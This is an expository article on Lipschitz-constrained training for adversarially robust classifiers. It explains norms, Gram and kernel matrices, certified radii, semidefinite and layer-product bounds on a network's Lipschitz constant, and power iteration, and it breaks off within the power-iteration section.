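# Lipschitz-constrained training for adversarial robustness, and the Gram-matrix and Nyström approximations that make it tractable

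## What are a network's sensitivity, its Lipschitz constant and its Gram matrices?

Lipschitz-constrained training is a family of methods for building classifiers that small changes to the input cannot fool. A classifier takes an input, such as an image, computes a score for each possible label and predicts the label with the highest score. Its Lipschitz constant is the maximum rate at which those scores can change as the input changes. If training keeps that constant small and known, a small change to the input changes the scores only a little, and the prediction stays the same if its score is far enough above the second-highest. Ordinary training does not control the constant. Computing the exact constant of a deep network also takes too much computation, so researchers use upper bounds, many of which come from Gram matrices, which are tables of inner products.

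### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, within a stated size limit, that an attacker chooses in order to change the model's prediction. Two groups described such perturbations independently around 2013, in rather different models. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) describes attacks on small neural networks and support vector machines (classifiers that place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the examples on either side). The attacker changes the input step by step in whichever direction lowers the "malicious" score fastest, staying within a fixed distance of the starting point. One target was a detector of malware in PDF files that used keyword counts as its features. The attacker could only add keywords, because removing content tends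 to corrupt a PDF, but with five to ten additions, malicious files got past a linear support vector machine almost every time.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples". Given an image and a wrong label, they searched for the smallest change to the image that would make the network output that label. Changes too faint to notice made AlexNet, a leading image-recognition network of the time, label every picture in one set an ostrich.

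Random noise of the same size does far less harm. Szegedy and colleagues tested a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 4.3% of the images. Perturbations chosen to cause errors reduced the network's accuracy to zero, though they averaged only 0.065 per pixel. Accuracy under typical disturbances is therefore a poor guide to accuracy under the worst one.

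Szegedy and colleagues offered a partial explanation by treating the network as a chain of operators. Each layer can enlarge the difference between two inputs by some factor, and these factors multiply from layer to layer. For AlexNet's eight layers, they computed upper bounds on these factors, from 2.75 in the first layer to 11 in the fifth. Leaving aside the network's normalisation steps, the product of the eight bounds is about 790,000, so the bounds do not rule out an invisible change in the pixels becoming an enormous one at the output. They noted that large bounds do not prove that adversarial examples exist, although small enough bounds guarantee that none can. They suggested penalising the bounds during training.

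### Norms and the Lipschitz constant

To call a change small, one needs a norm, a way of assigning a length to a list of numbers. Two norms dominate this subject. For a vector z with d entries they are

- the Euclidean norm, ‖z‖₂ = √(z₁² + … + z_d²);
- the maximum norm, ‖z‖∞ = the largest |zᵢ|.

A claim of robustness is hard to interpret unless it specifies the norm used to measure changes to the input. The vector (3, 4) has Euclidean norm 5 and maximum norm 4, but the gap can be much larger for images. Shifting each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit by 0.1 is a change of size 0.1 in the maximum norm and 2.8 in the Euclidean norm, while shifting a single pixel by 1 has size 1 in both. A small limit on the maximum norm therefore allows slight changes to every pixel but rules out a large change to any one of them. A Euclidean limit lets the attacker spread the change over many pixels or concentrate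 it in a few. Other norms suit other data. For PDF files, Biggio and colleagues summed the absolute differences because that sum is the number of added keywords.

With norms fixed for inputs and outputs, the Lipschitz constant of a function f is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of distinct inputs:

L = sup ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖.

(The symbol "sup" stands for the least upper bound, which is the maximum wherever a maximum exists.) Rearranged, the definition gives the inequality that Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, use to describe a network's sensitivity. For every input x and every perturbation δ,

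‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ L ‖δ‖.

If L is 3, a perturbation of length 0.1 can move the vector of scores by at most 0.3. Here f has to be the score function, because the predicted label jumps at a decision boundary. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that no classifier that ever changes its answer is Lipschitz in the strict sense, and that "a Lipschitz classifier" is shorthand for one with Lipschitz scores. The definition also ranges over all inputs, including unrealistic images, so one steep spot far from any real data is enough to make L large.

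The Lipschitz constant L of a smooth function f with a single output can also be written in terms of its gradient. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, states that for the Euclidean norm on a convex domain, L equals the largest value of ‖∇f(x)‖₂, the length of the gradient. This holds because the straight line between any two points in a convex domain stays inside it. The change in f between the points is the slope accumulated along that line, and the slope never exceeds the largest gradient length. If the domain has a gap, two points can be close together but connected only by a long detour. The values of f at those points can then differ by more than the largest gradient length times the distance between them, so the largest gradient length is only a lower bound on L.

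For example, the sigmoid function s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) has derivative s(1 − s), which peaks at ¼ when x = 0, so its Lipschitz constant is ¼. Luo notes that earlier literature gives the value as 1, which is a valid upper bound but four times larger than necessary. When the perturbation limit is in the maximum norm, the gradient's size is the sum of its entries' absolute values instead of its Euclidean length, because the attacker can push every coordinate at once in its worst direction. When f has several outputs, the matrix of all its partial derivatives replaces the gradient, and the operator norm measures its size.

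### Operator norms and the weight Gram matrix

The operator norm of a matrix W is the most that W can stretch a vector:

‖W‖ = the largest value of ‖Wv‖ / ‖v‖ over all non-zero v.

For the Euclidean norm, ‖W‖ is also called the spectral norm and equals the largest singular value of W. It matters for neural networks because a standard layer, x ↦ σ(Wx + b), multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a fixed vector b, and applies a nonlinear function σ, the activation, to each entry. The vector b cancels in the difference between two values of Wx + b. The most common activation, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, so it is 1-Lipschitz, meaning it never increases the distance between two points. With ReLU, only W can increase distances, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most ‖W‖. Some other activations can increase distances slightly. Luo lists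 a Lipschitz constant of about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU.

The attention layers of transformers, the architecture behind language models, do not fit this pattern, because the weights that multiply the input depend on the input. Brau and colleagues explain that standard attention therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

How does one find ‖W‖? The usual answer goes through a Gram matrix. For any list of vectors, the Gram matrix has as its entry (i, j) the inner product of vector i with vector j. Taking the columns of W as the list gives the weight Gram matrix, WᵀW. Its connection with stretching is immediate, since

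‖Wv‖₂² = (Wv)ᵀ(Wv) = vᵀ(WᵀW)v.

WᵀW is symmetric, so it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors of length 1, which it only rescales, by the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on. Any v of length 1 is a combination of these eigenvectors with coefficients cᵢ whose squares add up to 1. Substituting this combination gives ‖Wv‖₂² = λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + …, a weighted average of the eigenvalues. This average is at most the largest eigenvalue, and equals it when v is a corresponding eigenvector, so ‖W‖² = λmax(WᵀW).

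Take W = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], which sends (x, y) to (x + y, y). Its columns are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and their inner products give

WᵀW = [[1, 1], [1, 2]].

The eigenvalues solve λ² − 3λ + 1 = 0, so they are (3 ± √5)/2, or about 2.618 and 0.382. ‖W‖ is the square root of the larger one, about 1.618. As a check, the eigenvector for 2.618 is roughly (0.526, 0.851), of length 1, and W sends it to (1.377, 0.851), of length 1.618. The eigenvalues of W itself both equal 1, which would wrongly suggest that W does not stretch any vector. The result again depends on the choice of norm. In the maximum norm, W sends (1, 1), of size 1, to (2, 1), of size 2, and its operator norm is 2.

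### The kernel matrix

In a second branch of machine learning the same term refers to a table about data. A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that scores how similar two inputs are, and that equals an inner product ⟨Φ(x), Φ(x′)⟩ after some map Φ has turned each input into a vector of features. The Gaussian kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2σ²)), is the standard example; σ here is a width, unrelated to the activation above. Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel methods in machine learning*, define the Gram matrix, or kernel matrix, of inputs x₁, …, xₙ as the n × n table with entries k(xᵢ, xⱼ). For three points on a line at 0, 1 and 3, with σ = 1, it is approximately

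K = [[1, 0.61, 0.01], [0.61, 1, 0.14], [0.01, 0.14, 1]].

The kernel value is near 1 for neighbouring points and near 0 for distant ones. A kernel machine, such as a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, scores a new input by a weighted sum of its kernel values with the training points. Training and prediction need only kernel values, so, as Hofmann and colleagues stress, there is no need to write out the features, which may be infinite in number.

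The kernel matrix and WᵀW are both symmetric and positive semidefinite. *Notes on Kernel Methods in Machine Learning* (2025) defines positive semidefiniteness for kernels as the condition that Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢcⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) is nonnegative for all numbers cᵢ. This double sum is the squared length of a combination of feature vectors, just as vᵀWᵀWv is the squared length of Wv.

The two matrices have different uses, however. WᵀW has one row for each input of a layer and changes with every weight update, while the kernel matrix has one row for each data point and stays fixed for a given data set and kernel. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, the kernel matrix has 3.6 billion entries. Its largest eigenvalue does not measure sensitivity. If a data set consists of one point repeated n times, a Gaussian kernel matrix is all ones and its largest eigenvalue is n, even though repeating the point does not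 make any function steeper. Bounding the Lipschitz constant of a kernel machine requires a different Gram matrix, built from the machine's partial derivatives as elements of the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the space of functions that the kernel generates.

### Three measures of accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Brau and colleagues define robustness at a chosen perturbation size ε as the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which no perturbation up to ε changes the prediction. This share usually can't be computed for a deep network, because verifying even one input exactly can be prohibitively slow, so researchers bound it from above and below.

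Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after a particular attack. It is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, since a better attack might succeed where this one failed. Certified robust accuracy is the share that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε, where the certified radius is a perturbation size below which the prediction provably cannot change. This is a lower bound, since an input without a proof may still be robust. If a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and 600 of those survive an attack while 450 have certificates, its true robust accuracy is between 45% and 60%. Certified robust accuracy requires a correct prediction because a certificate only guarantees that the prediction won't change nearby, which can also be true of a wrong prediction.

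An attack-based test typically uses projected gradient descent, which changes the input step by step, following the gradient of the loss (the error score that training tries to lower) to make the loss as high as possible, and pulls the input back inside the permitted distance after each step. Adversarial training runs such an attack on the training inputs, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed inputs. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) formulated this training as a min-max problem.

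Both depend on a search that may miss the worst perturbation, so neither proves anything about perturbations the search did not try. Mądry and colleagues did find evidence that their search was reliable. When they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the losses it reached clustered tightly, with no outliers. They acknowledge that isolated worse points could still exist. In 2017, their best network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks, which is an upper estimate of its accuracy under the worst perturbations.

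The PDF experiments show that such an estimate can be far off. Against the plain gradient attack, the neural networks looked much more robust than the support vector machines. Biggio and colleagues traced this to flat regions of the networks' score function, where the gradient is close to zero and the attack stalls after a few steps. When they added a term that drew the search towards legitimate files, the attack no longer stalled, and far more malicious files evaded the same networks.

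## What does a known Lipschitz constant guarantee?

Given a Lipschitz constant L for a classifier's scores, one can turn the margin of any prediction (the score of the predicted class minus the score of the runner-up) into a certified radius. In the Euclidean norm,

certified radius = margin / (√2 · L),

and no perturbation shorter than this radius can change the prediction. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved this for classifiers with any number of classes. L need not be exact. Any upper bound gives a valid, if smaller, radius, whereas an L that is too small inflates the radius and voids the guarantee. Certificates are also cheap. L is the same for every input, so one computes it once, and after that each certificate needs only the scores that the network produces anyway.

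### Where the √2 comes from

Take an input for which class A has the highest score, and suppose an attacker adds a perturbation δ so that some rival class B overtakes it. The attacker has to close the gap between the two scores, which is at least as large as the margin. Lowering A's score by a and raising B's by b closes a + b of it. The vector of scores as a whole can move by at most L‖δ‖, so even if every other score stays put,

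√(a² + b²) ≤ L‖δ‖.

Under this limit, a + b is largest when a = b, because (a + b)² = 2(a² + b²) − (a − b)². The sum then equals √2·√(a² + b²), so the gap shrinks by at most √2·L‖δ‖. If that is less than the margin, no other class's score can reach the predicted class's score.

Suppose a network with L = 5 gives three classes the scores 7, 4 and 2. The margin is 3 and the certified radius is 3/(5√2), or about 0.42. A perturbation of length 0.4 can move the score vector by at most 2, so the margin shrinks by at most 2.83 and the first class stays ahead.

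The factor depends on the norm. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) proves that 2^((p−1)/p) replaces √2 when the same p-norm measures both inputs and scores. The factor is 1 for the sum of absolute values (p = 1), √2 for the Euclidean norm (p = 2) and 2 for the maximum norm. In the maximum norm, both scores can change by the full L‖δ‖ at once, while in the sum norm their changes can total at most L‖δ‖.

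A toy classifier whose two scores are the two input coordinates shows that none of these factors can be smaller in general. Here L = 1 in every norm. At the input (3, 1) the margin is 2, and the certified radii are 2 in the sum norm, 1.41 in the Euclidean norm and 1 in the maximum norm. The scores tie at (2, 2), which is exactly those distances from (3, 1) in the respective norms.

For other classifiers the formula is wasteful, because it assumes that one score falls while the other rises. If the scores are x₁ and a constant 0, only the first can change. At (2, 0) the formula certifies 1.41, although the nearest tie is 2 away. The remedy is to bound the difference between two scores directly. Tsuzuku and colleagues do this for networks whose last layer is a weight matrix with one row wᵢ for each class. If L_sub bounds the Lipschitz constant of everything before that layer, the gap between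 the predicted class t and a rival i cannot change faster than L_sub‖w_t − wᵢ‖. The certified radius is then the smallest value, over all rivals, of

(F_t(x) − Fᵢ(x)) / (L_sub ‖w_t − wᵢ‖),

where Fᵢ(x) is the score of class i. The rival that limits the radius need not be the runner-up, since a class with a lower score may have weights that differ more from those of the predicted class.

### Why a large margin is not enough

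Multiplying every score by ten multiplies both the margin and L by ten but doesn't change the predictions or their radii, so a margin is not evidence of robustness unless the Lipschitz constant is also known.

Brau and colleagues illustrate this with two classifiers and one CIFAR-10 image. A ResNet-56, a standard 56-layer image-recognition network, had no Lipschitz constraint and a margin of 10.2, yet a perturbation of Euclidean length about 0.07 reduced that margin to zero. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24, which by the formula corresponds to a margin of only about 0.34. Its safe distance was therefore more than three times larger than the ResNet's, even though its margin was thirty times smaller. The ResNet's margin fell by an average of about 146 per unit of distance, while a 1-Lipschitz network's margin can fall by at most √2 per unit.

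The ResNet's prediction changes at a distance of 0.07, whereas 0.24 is a lower bound for the 1-Lipschitz network, whose nearest change of label may be farther away. With two classes, we can say when the bound is exact. Suppose a single score with a Lipschitz constant of 1 is positive for one class and negative for the other. Moving from an input to the nearest point on the decision boundary brings the score to zero, so the score's absolute value at the input is at most the distance moved. The two are equal if the absolute value falls at a rate of 1 along the whole path.

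### Local and global guarantees

L is the steepest slope anywhere, but a small perturbation only meets the slopes near the input. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, derived a guarantee from those nearby slopes. Let c be the predicted class, and draw a ball of radius R around the input x. For each rival class j, let K_j(R) be the largest value inside the ball of ‖∇f_c − ∇f_j‖, the length of the gradient of the gap between the two scores. Then no perturbation of size up to

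the smaller of R and min_j (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / K_j(R)

can change the prediction. The proof follows the slope along the straight line from x to x + δ. As long as that line stays inside the ball, the gap cannot shrink by more than K_j(R)‖δ‖. R caps the guarantee because K_j(R) does not limit the slopes outside the ball. A larger ball raises the cap but may take in steeper places, so one searches for the R that gives the best result. For a linear classifier the slopes are the same everywhere and the guarantee equals the exact distance to the boundary.

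For example, suppose the input is a single number x and the gap between two scores is tanh(5x), an S-shaped curve that is steep around 0 and almost flat elsewhere. The prediction changes at x = 0, so an input at x = 1 is 1 away from the boundary, and its gap is almost exactly 1. The steepest slope is 5, at x = 0, so the global guarantee is 1/5 = 0.2. Within 0.74 of the input, the slope stays below 1.3, so the local guarantee is about 0.74.

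Hein and Andriushchenko expected good classifiers to be nearly constant over large regions, with sharp transitions in between. A global Lipschitz constant would then reflect only the transitions. They compared guarantees based on global and local constants for networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. The global guarantee was smaller in every setting. On average, it was 69% of the local one on MNIST without regularisation, and only 13% on CIFAR-10 with dropout, which switches off random units during training. They concluded that global constants would be too coarse to be useful for deep networks.

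Their local guarantee must be computed afresh for every input. It also requires scores with continuous gradients, which rules out plain ReLU, so they used a smooth approximation. They derived the guarantee only for kernel machines with a Gaussian kernel and for networks with one hidden layer, because in deeper networks almost every path from input to output needs separate treatment.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, answer the objection to global constants with a theorem. If a classifier's local constants certify a finite set of points at radius ε, then there is another classifier that gives those points the same labels and certifies all of them at radius ε with its global constant. Points with different labels must be more than 2ε apart. Otherwise, the point halfway between them would lie within ε of both, and the first classifier would have to give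 it both labels. The second classifier gives every location in the input space the label of the nearest point in the set. Its score is the distance to the boundary between the labels, positive on one side and negative on the other. This score has a slope of 1 everywhere, and every point in the set lies more than ε from the boundary. In the one-dimensional example, replacing tanh(5x) with x keeps the boundary at 0 and raises the global guarantee at x = 1 from 0.2 to 1, which is the point's full distance from the boundary.

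The theorem shows that such a classifier exists. Leino and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find it, and that a computed bound on the global constant may be loose even when the constant itself is small. The theorem also covers only a given set of points, so it does not show how well the classifier would do on new data.

Measurements by Tsuzuku and colleagues suggest that the computed bound was the larger problem. They compared a small convolutional network under ordinary training and under Lipschitz-margin training, which rewards margins that are large relative to the bound on L. They then split the gap between the certified radius and the smallest perturbation that fooled the network into three factors.

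| Source of the shortfall | Ordinary training | Lipschitz-margin training |
|---|---|---|
| Computed bound on L against the true global constant | 39.9 | 1.42 |
| Global constant against the local constant | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Local constant against the smallest perturbation found | 1.82 | 1.15 |

These figures are estimates because Tsuzuku and colleagues did not know the true constants. They used the largest gradients they could find, which may be too small, and their attack may have missed shorter perturbations. Even so, using a global constant instead of a local one accounts for little of the shortfall in either network, while the computed bound was about 40 times too large after ordinary training. Hein and Andriushchenko's global figure was also a computed bound, the product of one norm per layer, so multiplying the norms may account for part of the gap they measured.

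Training also raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02, above 0.97, the median size of the perturbations that fooled the ordinary network. Global constants have since worked at a far larger scale than the 2017 prediction allowed. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses them to certify networks with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and improves certified robust accuracy at radius 1 by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks.

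### One norm, and stability without correctness

A certified radius holds for the norm in which L was measured. It can be converted to another norm, but the result may be weak. Shifting each of an image's 784 pixels by t moves the image a Euclidean distance of 28t, so Tsuzuku and colleagues' median radius of 1.02 covers shifts of only about 0.036 per pixel. Kolter and Wong's method, which was designed for the maximum norm, certified more than 94% of examples against shifts of 0.1 with the same network. Tsuzuku and colleagues concede that their own guarantee is inferior in that norm, though it takes much less computation. A Euclidean radius is better suited to concentrated changes. Changing a single pixel moves the image by at most 1, which is less than the median radius, so for more than half of the test images no such change can alter the prediction.

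Some changes that look harmless are large in all of these norms. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel, for example, can change so many pixel values that a certificate for small perturbations does not cover the shifted image.

A certificate can cover a wrong prediction as well as a right one. Brau and colleagues point out that certifying correctness would require knowing the true label when the prediction is made. At the extreme, a classifier that gives all inputs the same label has L = 0 and an unlimited certified radius at every input.

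A larger certified radius is not always better. Hein and Andriushchenko altered a handwritten 1 until various classifiers changed their answer. For the classifiers they had trained to be robust, the change was so large that the digit looked like something between a 1 and an 8, and the new answer was reasonable. A certificate that covered this altered digit would have guaranteed the wrong label.

A classifier that gives more than one label cannot have a useful certified radius at every input, because some inputs lie arbitrarily close to a decision boundary. Leino and colleagues let the classifier abstain on these inputs. If it answers only when the certified radius is at least ε/2, it never gives different labels to two inputs within ε of each other, because the point halfway between them lies in both certified balls and can have only one label. This holds for all inputs, including untested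 ones.

### A guarantee for the average loss

A Lipschitz constant also limits how much a model's average loss can grow when the data change. *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness* (Cranko, Shi and colleagues, 2021) measures the change in the data by transport distance, which is the smallest total movement needed to rearrange one distribution into another. Moving a share m of the probability over a distance d adds m·d to the total. For example, moving all of the probability by 0.1 adds 0.1, and so does moving a tenth of it by 1.

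Let f be the loss as a function of the input, with Lipschitz constant L, and let μ be the distribution of the data. Then

worst average loss within transport distance r of μ ≤ average loss under μ + r·L.

The inequality follows from the definitions. Moving a share m over a distance d raises the average loss by at most m·d·L. All the moves together therefore raise it by at most L times the sum of m·d over the moves, and that sum is at most r.

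When f is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph, the two sides are equal. The slope of a convex function in a given direction never decreases as one moves in that direction, so far enough out there are slopes as close to L as one likes. An adversary can therefore use up the budget r by moving a tiny share of the probability far enough in the right direction, which raises the average by almost r·L. For example, suppose f(x) = |x|, all the probability is at 0, and r = 3. The average loss is 0 and L is 1, so the bound is 3. Moving all the probability to x = 3 uses the whole budget and raises the average loss to 3.

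If we cap the loss at 1, so that f(x) = min(|x|, 1), L is still 1 and the bound is still 3. The true worst case is 1, which the adversary reaches by moving all the probability to x = 1. Using the rest of the budget doesn't increase the loss, so the bound is too high by 2. If all the probability starts at x = 1, the bound is 4 and the true worst case is still 1, so the bound is too high by 3.

Cranko and colleagues limit this excess by comparing f with its convex envelope, the largest convex function that nowhere exceeds f. The excess is at most

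r·L(f) − max{0, r·L(env f) − average of (f − env f)},

where L(f) and L(env f) are the Lipschitz constants of f and of its envelope, and the average is over μ. The envelope of the capped loss is the constant 0, because a convex function on the whole line cannot level off at a positive height on both sides after a dip. The formula then allows an excess of up to 3, the value that occurs when the probability starts at x = 1. Cranko and colleagues prove that this limit is the best possible over all starting distributions on a set where f reaches its maximum.

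Support vector machines use the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)), where w·x + b is a linear score and the label y is +1 or −1. This loss is convex in x and has Lipschitz constant ‖w‖, so its worst average over all distributions within transport distance r of the training data equals its average on the training data plus r‖w‖. Training that minimises this sum therefore minimises the worst average. If the average loss is 0.08, ‖w‖ is 2 and r is 0.1, the worst average is 0.28. Every misclassified input has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the error rate under any of those distributions is at most 28%.

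This example assumes that the adversary changes inputs but not labels. In an earlier version of the paper, Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2020) cover this case by giving any change of label an infinite cost.

A deep network's loss is generally not convex in the input, even if it is convex in the scores, so the regularised loss is only an upper bound. It may also be only an upper bound for a convex loss if inputs are restricted to a bounded region, such as images with pixel values between 0 and 1, because the adversary may have no room for a long move. However, the Lipschitz bound then has to hold only on valid inputs, so L may be smaller.

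The bound extends to adversarial risk, the average over inputs of the highest loss an attacker can cause by moving each input by at most r. Adversarial training tries to minimise this quantity. Since no part of the probability travels further than r, the attacker's distribution lies within transport distance r of the original, and

adversarial risk ≤ worst average loss within transport distance r ≤ average loss + r·L.

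The outer inequality doesn't require transport theory, because the loss at each input rises by at most r·L. Transport theory shows that the same penalty also bounds the increase in risk from a stronger attacker, whose budget of r applies only on average. With r = 0.1, this attacker can leave nine inputs in ten unchanged and move the tenth by 1. Cranko and colleagues prove that the risk from such an attacker equals the worst average loss in the transport ball if the loss is continuous and the distribution lies in a bounded region with no probability concentrated on single points. A finite training set violates the last condition, so in that case the attacker's risk is only guaranteed to be at most the worst average loss in the ball.

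Cranko and colleagues tested how much the bound overstates adversarial risk. They generated 100 random kernel machines, each a weighted sum of 100 Gaussian kernels centred on MNIST digits, with weights drawn between −2 and 2. They attacked each machine with projected gradient descent, using perturbations of Euclidean length up to 3 or of maximum norm up to 0.3, and compared the resulting risk with the bound, which is the average loss plus r·L. The two values were close for nearly all the machines.

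The attack may have missed the worst perturbations, in which case the real gap is even smaller. But L came from a numerical search, which can miss the steepest point and make the bound look tighter than it is. The functions were also random and fairly smooth, unlike a trained deep network. Using the bound in training requires a guaranteed value of L, which the search cannot provide. For kernel machines, Cranko and colleagues approximate L by Nyström sampling.

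## How is a network's Lipschitz constant bounded from its layers?

The usual way to get a guaranteed L for a deep network is to bound how much each layer can stretch a distance and then combine the bounds. The exact constant would give larger certified radii, but Scaman and Virmaux proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) that computing it is NP-hard, even for a network with only two weight matrices and a ReLU between them, so no efficient algorithm is known that works for every such network.

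### Why the exact constant is out of reach

The network f(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x) is linear over any region of inputs where no hidden unit switches on or off. Its matrix there is W₂DW₁, where D is diagonal, with a 1 for each unit that is on (slope 1) and a 0 for each unit that is off (slope 0). The Lipschitz constant L is the largest operator norm among the matrices that occur as the input varies. With 100 hidden units, there can be up to 2¹⁰⁰ such matrices, or about 10³⁰.

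The proof uses a network whose single output is the sum of its hidden units. The gradient is then the sum of the weight vectors of the units that are on, so finding L means finding the subset of weight vectors with the longest sum. Whether a vector lengthens the sum depends on which others are already in it, so the subset cannot be chosen one unit at a time. The squared length is a convex quadratic function of the on-off pattern, and maximising such functions over all patterns is known to be NP-hard.

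### Multiplying the layer norms

The simplest upper bound uses the fact that stretching factors multiply from layer to layer. For weight matrices W₁, …, W_K with 1-Lipschitz activations between them,

L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_K‖.

Many image networks also have skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. If the block's constant is at most B, the constant with the connection is at most 1 + B. Batch normalisation, which rescales each channel of the data, also has a Lipschitz constant. Delattre and colleagues note that researchers rarely include it, and a product of layer constants that omits it is not a bound for the whole network.

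The product of the layers' norms can be far larger than the true constant because different layers may stretch different directions. For example, if the first layer is diag(2, 0.1) and the second is diag(0.1, 2), each has norm 2, so the bound is 4. But together they multiply both coordinates by 0.2, and the true constant is still 0.2 with a ReLU between them. The bound is exact only if the direction one layer stretches most lines up, after the activation, with the direction the next layer stretches most.

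Scaman and Virmaux measured the gap on small networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer. With only two inputs, a search over a fine grid comes close to the true constant. They also tested their own bound, SeqLip, which accounts for the alignment of neighbouring layers. It splits each inner weight matrix between the activations on either side, finds the on-off pattern that gives the largest norm at each activation, and multiplies these norms.

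| Weight layers | Product of norms | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

As depth increased from four layers to ten, the product grew almost 600-fold, while the grid value less than tripled. For AlexNet, the product was about 36 million and SeqLip gave about 5.5 million, but nobody knows how far either is from the true Lipschitz constant. The SeqLip figure is also not strictly a bound, because in large layers Scaman and Virmaux had to search for the worst pattern by gradient ascent, which can miss it, and they kept only the 200 largest singular values of each layer.

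### Semidefinite bounds

The product bound also ignores the fact that the slopes of ReLU, sigmoid and tanh always lie between 0 and 1. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the bound holds for any 1-Lipschitz activation, not just those with slopes in this range. LipSDP, a 2019 method described in the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), uses the narrower range.

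For the two-layer network, let Δx be the difference between two inputs and Δz the resulting difference in the hidden units' outputs. Because the slopes lie between 0 and 1, each Δzᵢ has the same sign as (W₁Δx)ᵢ and is no larger, so Δzᵢ((W₁Δx)ᵢ − Δzᵢ) is never negative. Now look for nonnegative weights tᵢ and a number ρ such that, for all vectors Δx and Δz,

‖W₂Δz‖² + 2 Σᵢ tᵢΔzᵢ((W₁Δx)ᵢ − Δzᵢ) ≤ ρ‖Δx‖².

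For differences that the network can produce, the sum is at least zero, so dropping it leaves ‖W₂Δz‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖², and L ≤ √ρ. The condition is equivalent to a certain symmetric matrix having no positive eigenvalues. Finding the smallest such ρ is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem that standard solvers can handle. In the diagonal example, the weights 0.01 and 4 allow ρ = 0.04, so the bound is 0.2, which is the exact constant.

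The drawback is cost. The matrix grows with the depth of the network, and Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, consider it challenging to solve the program and enforce it in training even for small networks. They propose a cheaper bound, LipLT, which splits ReLU into a linear half and a remainder: ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. The remainder is ½-Lipschitz, so

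L ≤ ½‖W₂W₁‖ + ½‖W₂‖‖W₁‖.

The first term accounts for layers cancelling each other, and the sum never exceeds the product bound. In the diagonal example, the sum is 0.1 + 2 = 2.1, about halfway between the true Lipschitz constant and the product bound. Fazlyab and colleagues extend the idea to deeper networks and find it much tighter than the product bound, though less accurate than LipSDP.

Newer methods reduce the computation that the semidefinite approach needs by breaking the large program into small ones. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) compares two of them. ECLipsE gives bounds nearly as tight as LipSDP's, while ECLipsE-Fast takes less computation but usually gives looser bounds. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) tightens the bounds further by considering only a limited region of inputs, so its results hold only there.

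### Power iteration

Training changes the weights at every step, so a bound used in training has to be fast, and most methods go back to the norms of individual layers. A full singular value decomposition gives the norm of a matrix, but in Delattre and colleagues' tests it took 1.47 seconds for one matrix of 2,000 by 1,000 entries. Power iteration is the classical shortcut:

1. Choose a starting vector v of length 1, usually at random.
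2. Multiply it by WᵀW.
3. Rescale the result to length 1 and repeat from step 2.
4. After the last round, take ‖Wv‖ as the estimate of ‖W‖.

Power iteration works because each multiplication by WᵀW scales the part of v along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue. The part with the largest eigenvalue grows fastest and soon dominates.

For the earlier matrix W = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], whose norm is 1.6180, we can start at v = (1, 0). Wv is also (1, 0), so the first estimate is its length, 1. Multiplying v by WᵀW = [[1, 1], [1, 2]] gives (1, 1), which rescales to (0.707, 0.707). Multiplying this by W gives (1.414, 0.707), whose length, 1.581, is the second estimate. The next round gives a multiple of (2, 3), which rescales to (0.555, 0.832), and the estimate rises to 1.617.

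Power iteration's estimates approach ‖W‖ from below, because ‖W‖ is the largest value of ‖Wv‖ over all vectors v of length 1 and the method tests only some of them. Stopping early therefore gives a number that is too small, but a certificate needs an upper bound.

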